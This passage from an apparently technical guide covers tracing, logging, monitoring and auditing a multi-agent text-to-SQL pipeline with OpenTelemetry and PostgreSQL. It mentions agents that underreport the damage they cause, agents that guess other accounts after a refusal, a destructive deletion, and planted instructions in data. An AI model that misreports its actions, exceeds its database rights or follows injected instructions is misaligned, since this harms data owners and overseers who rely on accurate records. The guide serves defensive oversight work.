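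The row counts should come from the database, since agents often give incomplete reports of the damage they cause. An agent's written reasoning is also weak evidence of why it acted. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what they write when told to.

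### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It represents each operation as a span, a record with a start time, an end time and named fields called attributes. Each span also includes the identifiers of its trace and of the span that started it, so a program can reconstruct the whole request.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common attribute names so different tools can read the same trace. One run of the shop's rewriter would be an `invoke_agent` span with the agent's name and version, the conversation ID and the token count. Each model call and each tool call has its own span.

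The attribute `gen_ai.request.model` records the model the pipeline requested, such as "gpt-4" in the conventions' example, and `gen_ai.response.model` records the model that replied, such as "gpt-4-0613". A pipeline that requests a general name like "gpt-4" can start receiving a new version without any change to its code, and the second attribute shows when this happens. Another attribute records why the model stopped writing. The value "length" means that the response hit its output limit, as happened in Han and Kim's experiment.

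By default, the trace omits the text of prompts, messages and standing instructions. Recording them is opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. Greptime (2026) notes the same default in OpenTelemetry's recording library for OpenAI models. A builder who installs such a library and changes nothing will know how long the rewriter took and how many tokens it used, but not what it wrote. The builder also has to add attributes for anything specific to the pipeline, such as the validator's verdict or the columns left after schema trimming.

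The names may still change. Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved its generative-AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Older recording libraries are supposed to keep the old names until the builder opts in to the new ones, so two agents built with different libraries can record the same fact under different names. A dashboard that searches for only one name would leave out some agents without showing an error.

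Weaver, a tool from the same project, can check recorded data against the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test in which agents wrote the recording code for new frameworks and checked its output with Weaver before engineers reviewed it.

### Joining the trace to the database's log

The pipeline writes its own trace, so a bug or a misbehaving agent can leave events out of it. The database can keep an independent record. PostgreSQL can log every statement with its time, account and session, and the pgAudit extension adds the type of statement and the tables involved. PostgreSQL's ordinary log also records refused statements as errors.

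This record is independent only if the agent can't alter it. The agent's account must not have administrator rights, because an administrator can switch logging off. The server should also copy each entry promptly to storage the agent has no credentials for.

To connect the two records, ordinary code can add the trace's identifier to each statement as a comment just before sending it:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE order_date >= '2026-11-01' AND order_date < '2026-12-01' /* trace 4f1c */`

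The database ignores the comment when it runs the query but copies it into the log. The code should first remove any comments the model wrote, because an instruction hidden in the data could otherwise lead the model to label a statement with another request's identifier.

A program can then compare the records every night. If a statement appears only in the database's log, something used the pipeline's account without recording a trace. If it appears only in the trace, it may never have reached the database, or the log may have lost entries. Comparing row counts as well requires some setup, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for SQL databases client operations* lists the number of returned rows as opt-in.

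If all users share one service account, the database's log shows the same identity on every line, and an auditor can tell who asked only from the trace. Even together, the trace and the database log don't cover everything. The PocketOS deletion went through the hosting provider's API, so an auditor would also have needed the provider's log.

### Keeping the logs private

A full trace can hold anything users typed and anything the database returned, so people with access to the logs may be able to read rows they don't have permission to see in the database. Data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR also apply to logs that identify people.

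A common precaution is to sanitise each logged query by replacing its values with question marks. This can destroy the evidence. Suppose the generator searches for November 2025 instead of November 2026. After sanitising, the right query and the wrong one both read:

`SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders WHERE order_date >= ? AND order_date < ?`

Under OpenTelemetry's rules, recording software should leave the text of a parameterised query unchanged, because the program sends the values separately and the text is unlikely to contain sensitive data. That reasoning often fails for text-to-SQL pipelines, because models tend to write names and dates directly into the SQL.

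One solution is to keep two records. The basic record contains times, versions, verdicts, row counts and sanitised SQL, and most of the team can read it. The restricted record contains the full questions, queries and answers. Only a few people can open it, and the system logs each time they do and automatically deletes entries after a fixed period. If that period is 30 days, an auditor who comes once a quarter will have no access to two thirds of the quarter's restricted entries.

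The restricted record can store a hash of the rows instead of whole result tables, so that a reviewer can check whether a rerun returns the same data. A plain hash gives little protection to a short result, because anyone can hash every likely value and look for a match. The program should therefore mix in a secret key.

Codes can also replace names. If "Ana" becomes "C1" throughout a trace, a reviewer can still check that the rewritten prompt refers to the same customer, but can't tell whether the user misspelled the name.

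Commey advises removing personal data before sending logs to a model judge in the cloud. Logs can also contain instructions that an attacker planted in the database, so a model that reads them should have no tools that could act on those instructions.

### Signals from live traffic

Some faults change figures that a program can calculate without knowing the right answers.

| Signal | Fault it may point to | Harmless explanation |
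|---|---|---|
| More rejections | The validator has become too strict, or can't see part of the schema | Users have begun asking about a new topic |
| More retries per question | The generator uses old column names or the wrong SQL dialect | Users are asking harder questions |
| More empty results | A filter uses a value that doesn't exist, such as "canceled" for "cancelled" | The true answer is more often "none" |
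| Greater distance between question and rewrite | The rewriter adds or drops conditions | More follow-ups such as "And in October?", which need long rewrites |
| More refused statements | An agent is attempting things beyond its rights, perhaps because of a planted instruction | An administrator has tightened the rights |
| More rephrased questions | Answers miss what users meant | Users are exploring the data |

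Signals are more informative when read together. If rejections and rephrasing both rise, the validator is probably rejecting good questions and users are rewording them. A rise in rejections alone may only mean that users are asking for things the database doesn't contain.

Distance is the crudest of these measures. A program can convert the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measure the distance between them. Changing "customers" to "orders" may barely change the distance, while spelling out "last month" as two full dates may change it more. Rewrites with a large distance are worth reading, but a small distance doesn't show that a rewrite is safe.

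A user counts as rephrasing if they send a similar question within, say, five minutes. A shop owner who reads "Three customers ordered last month" and knows that Cara didn't order will probably ask again. This signal misses the most convincing mistakes, because users who believe a wrong answer don't rephrase their question.

Even one refused statement may be serious. If a pipeline normally causes none, an operator should investigate each one instead of waiting for the number to rise. The same applies to failed logins, since agents in the database tests tried to guess other accounts after a refusal.

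Commey lists further figures to track, including token use, user ratings for each model version and how often users ask for a human.

All these rates vary by chance. Suppose the pipeline receives 300 questions a day and normally rejects 8% of them, or 24. The standard deviation is

√(300 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 4.7

On nearly every normal day, the number of rejections will be within three standard deviations of the average, or between about 10 and 38. An operator who watches six signals and sets each alarm at three standard deviations will get about six false alarms a year. At two standard deviations there would be about 100, and people would soon ignore them. These figures assume that all days are alike. If Mondays are different, the operator should compare them only with other Mondays.

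Alarms like these detect changes, so they miss faults that were there from the start. The Chicago validator always rejected certain valid questions, and in live use those rejections would have been part of its normal rejection rate.

### Daily test questions and alarms

A small set of fixed questions with known answers can reveal a change before users notice it. Most should run on a frozen copy of the database with a fixed date, so that a different result can come only from the models, the instructions or the code. A few should run on the live database, where a program runs the reference query at the same time and compares the results.

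For example, if the researchers had asked the Chicago pipeline a question with a seven-digit answer every day, they would have seen when it started copying long numbers correctly, and could have compared that day with the provider's release dates.

The size of the set limits what it can detect. If a change breaks 5% of the questions users ask, a random set of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If it breaks only 1%, the chance is about 40%. Running the same 50 again the next day doesn't help much, so the builder should replace some of them regularly. When one answer changes, the program should repeat that question several times before raising an alarm, because the models' randomness may be the cause.

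The full test set should run as soon as the model or the database schema changes. A model change appears as a new value in the attribute that records which model replied. Commey recommends requesting a fixed model version wherever the provider offers one, and rerunning the tests after even a minor update. A program can detect schema changes by hashing the list of tables, columns and types every hour.

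The data can also change meaning while the schema stays the same. If the shop starts using the status "refunded", a query that excludes only cancelled orders will count refunded ones without raising an error. The program should also check for new values in columns such as status.

For planned releases, Commey suggests giving the new version 5–10% of the traffic for 24 to 48 hours and going back to the old one if the figures get worse. This suits a busy service, but at 300 questions a day the new version would answer at most 60 in 48 hours. With an 8% rejection rate, it would reject about five, too few to reveal anything except a severe fault. A smaller operator can instead run the new version on every live question without showing users its answers, then examine the cases where its results differ. This roughly doubles the cost during the test, and the new version needs a read-only account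 so that it doesn't repeat changes to the data.

### The audit, step by step

An audit checks the whole system at one point in time. Someone other than the builder should lead it, because the builder may explain away odd results or remember the test questions.

1. Map the rights and hand-offs. The auditor reads each account's rights from the database itself, since the documentation may be out of date, and searches for passwords and tokens that an agent could find. The map also lists what each agent receives and passes on. Any right that nobody can justify should go before testing begins.
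2. Collect the artefacts, meaning the records and test materials that the later steps need, and note the exact versions of everything under test.
3. Test each agent separately, with correct inputs. The validator gets flawed and valid questions, the rewriter gets questions with several conditions, and the generator gets complete, unambiguous ones. The SQL checker gets right and wrong queries, the database agent gets forbidden statements on a disposable copy, and the answer writer gets results with long numbers.
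4. Test the whole pipeline on questions that the builder has never seen, several times each. The auditor then plants errors in successful runs and records how many reach the user.
5. Draw a random sample of live requests and have people check them.
6. Rehearse recovery from a damaged database and from a faulty release.
7. Report the results, including what nobody tested.

For the second step, Commey proposes a list called the Minimum Viable Evaluation Suite. Its core applies to every application, and it has additions for systems that retrieve documents and for agents. The table applies the core and the agent list to a text-to-SQL pipeline.

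| Artefact | In a text-to-SQL pipeline |
|---|---|
| Reference test set | Questions with reviewed reference queries |
| Prompt and model versions | The exact instructions and model behind each agent |
| Automated checks | The scoring program and the syntax and schema checks |
| Human calibration sample | Cases that people marked, to test a model judge against |
| Task traces | The full record of each request |
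| Tool logs | The database's own log |
| Sandbox outputs | Disposable copies of the database before and after each test |
| Approval records | Who approved each change, and the exact statement they saw |

Parts of the list for retrieval systems are also useful, including unanswerable questions, which test the validator, and logs of what the system retrieved. Here, those logs show which columns the pipeline kept when it trimmed the schema.

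Commey also requires evidence that each check works. For example, a log of 9,000 queries that the SQL checker accepted means little unless someone has measured how many wrong queries the checker lets through.

The suite is meant mainly for systems built on a single model, so an auditor of a multi-agent pipeline should add the map of hand-offs, the list of database rights and the date of the last successful restore. Commey's experiments tested prompts, not the suite itself. There is no evidence yet that teams with these artefacts find more faults, but an auditor couldn't carry out several of the steps without traces or version records.

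### Estimating failures from a sample

Suppose the pipeline receives 10,000 requests in a month, rejects 800 and answers 9,200. It appears to be working well, since the dashboard shows that 99% of the queries ran without error. The auditor picks 200 rejections and 300 answers at random for reviewers to check.

| Outcome | Requests | Checked | Wrong | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 800 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 240 |
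| Answered | 9,200 | 300 | 27 (9%) | 828 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 87 | 1,068 |

About 10.7% of requests failed. To estimate this rate, the auditor has to scale up the results for each group separately, because rejections make up 40% of the sample but only 8% of the traffic. Dividing the 87 failures by the 500 sampled requests gives 17.4%, which is far too high.

The standard error of the total is

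√(800² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 9,200² × 0.09 × 0.91 / 300) = 154

so the 95% interval is 1,068 ± 302, or roughly 770 to 1,370 failures. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the answers. Checking 60 rejections and 440 answers would have reduced the margin to about 260, but the estimate of wrong rejections would then have been 30% ± 12 points instead of ± 6. The better split depends on whether the auditor cares more about the total or about the validator.

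The sample can also be used to estimate how well the validator performs on real traffic. Suppose nine of the 27 wrong answers were to questions that the pipeline should have rejected. That scales up to 276 false acceptances. Adding the 560 correct rejections gives about 836 flawed questions, of which the validator caught 67%. It wrongly rejected 240 of the other 9,164 questions, or 2.6%. These estimates are rough because they depend on only nine cases, but they come from the shop's own users rather than a benchmark.

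Reviewers should write their own query before they see the pipeline's, so that a plausible answer doesn't influence them. They also need to check requests soon after they are made, or use a saved copy of the data, because later corrections to the orders could make a right answer look wrong. The auditor must decide in advance whether an answer counts as wrong if the pipeline used one of several valid readings of the question without telling the user. At ten minutes each, checking 500 requests takes one reviewer about 83 hours.

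Rare but serious errors need a different calculation. Suppose none of the 300 answers showed a user a record they had no right to see. If the true rate of such errors is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, so there could still be up to about 92 such errors among the 9,200 answers. This is the rule of three: after n cases without an error, the upper limit is about 3/n. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need 3,000 cases without a serious error.

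Searching the logs for errors like these is more practical than enlarging the sample. A program can list every change to the data, every refused statement and every query on a sensitive column for a person to check. The auditor should keep these cases out of the failure estimate because they are not a random sample.

### Rehearsing recovery and reporting

For the recovery test, someone deletes the orders table from a full copy of the live system without warning the person on duty. The person on duty then restores it using only the instructions and credentials they would have in a real incident. The auditor measures how long this takes and how many orders are missing afterwards. If the last backup ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion happened at 5 p.m., the backup alone can't restore orders placed in those 15 hours.

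The rehearsal should include stopping the agent. In PostgreSQL, removing an account's right to log in doesn't close its open connections, so an agent could keep deleting rows after an operator believed it was locked out. The operator also has to close those connections.

The team should also practise restoring an earlier version of the instructions. Restoring it doesn't undo changes that the faulty version made to the data, so someone has to find those changes in the database's log and decide which to reverse.

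The audit report should give the failure estimates with their intervals, the versions they apply to and the traces behind each finding. If it attributes failures to particular agents, it should state which definition of cause it uses. Each fault needs a deadline and a person responsible for fixing it. The report should also name the changes that would require a new audit, such as a different model or wider database permissions.

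Successive audits sample different requests, so the paired test for versions that answer the same questions can't be used to compare them. Suppose reviewers find 18 wrong answers in 300 at the next audit, compared with 27 in 300 this time. That is a third fewer errors in the sample, but the 95% interval for the change in the error rate runs from a fall of 7.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.2.
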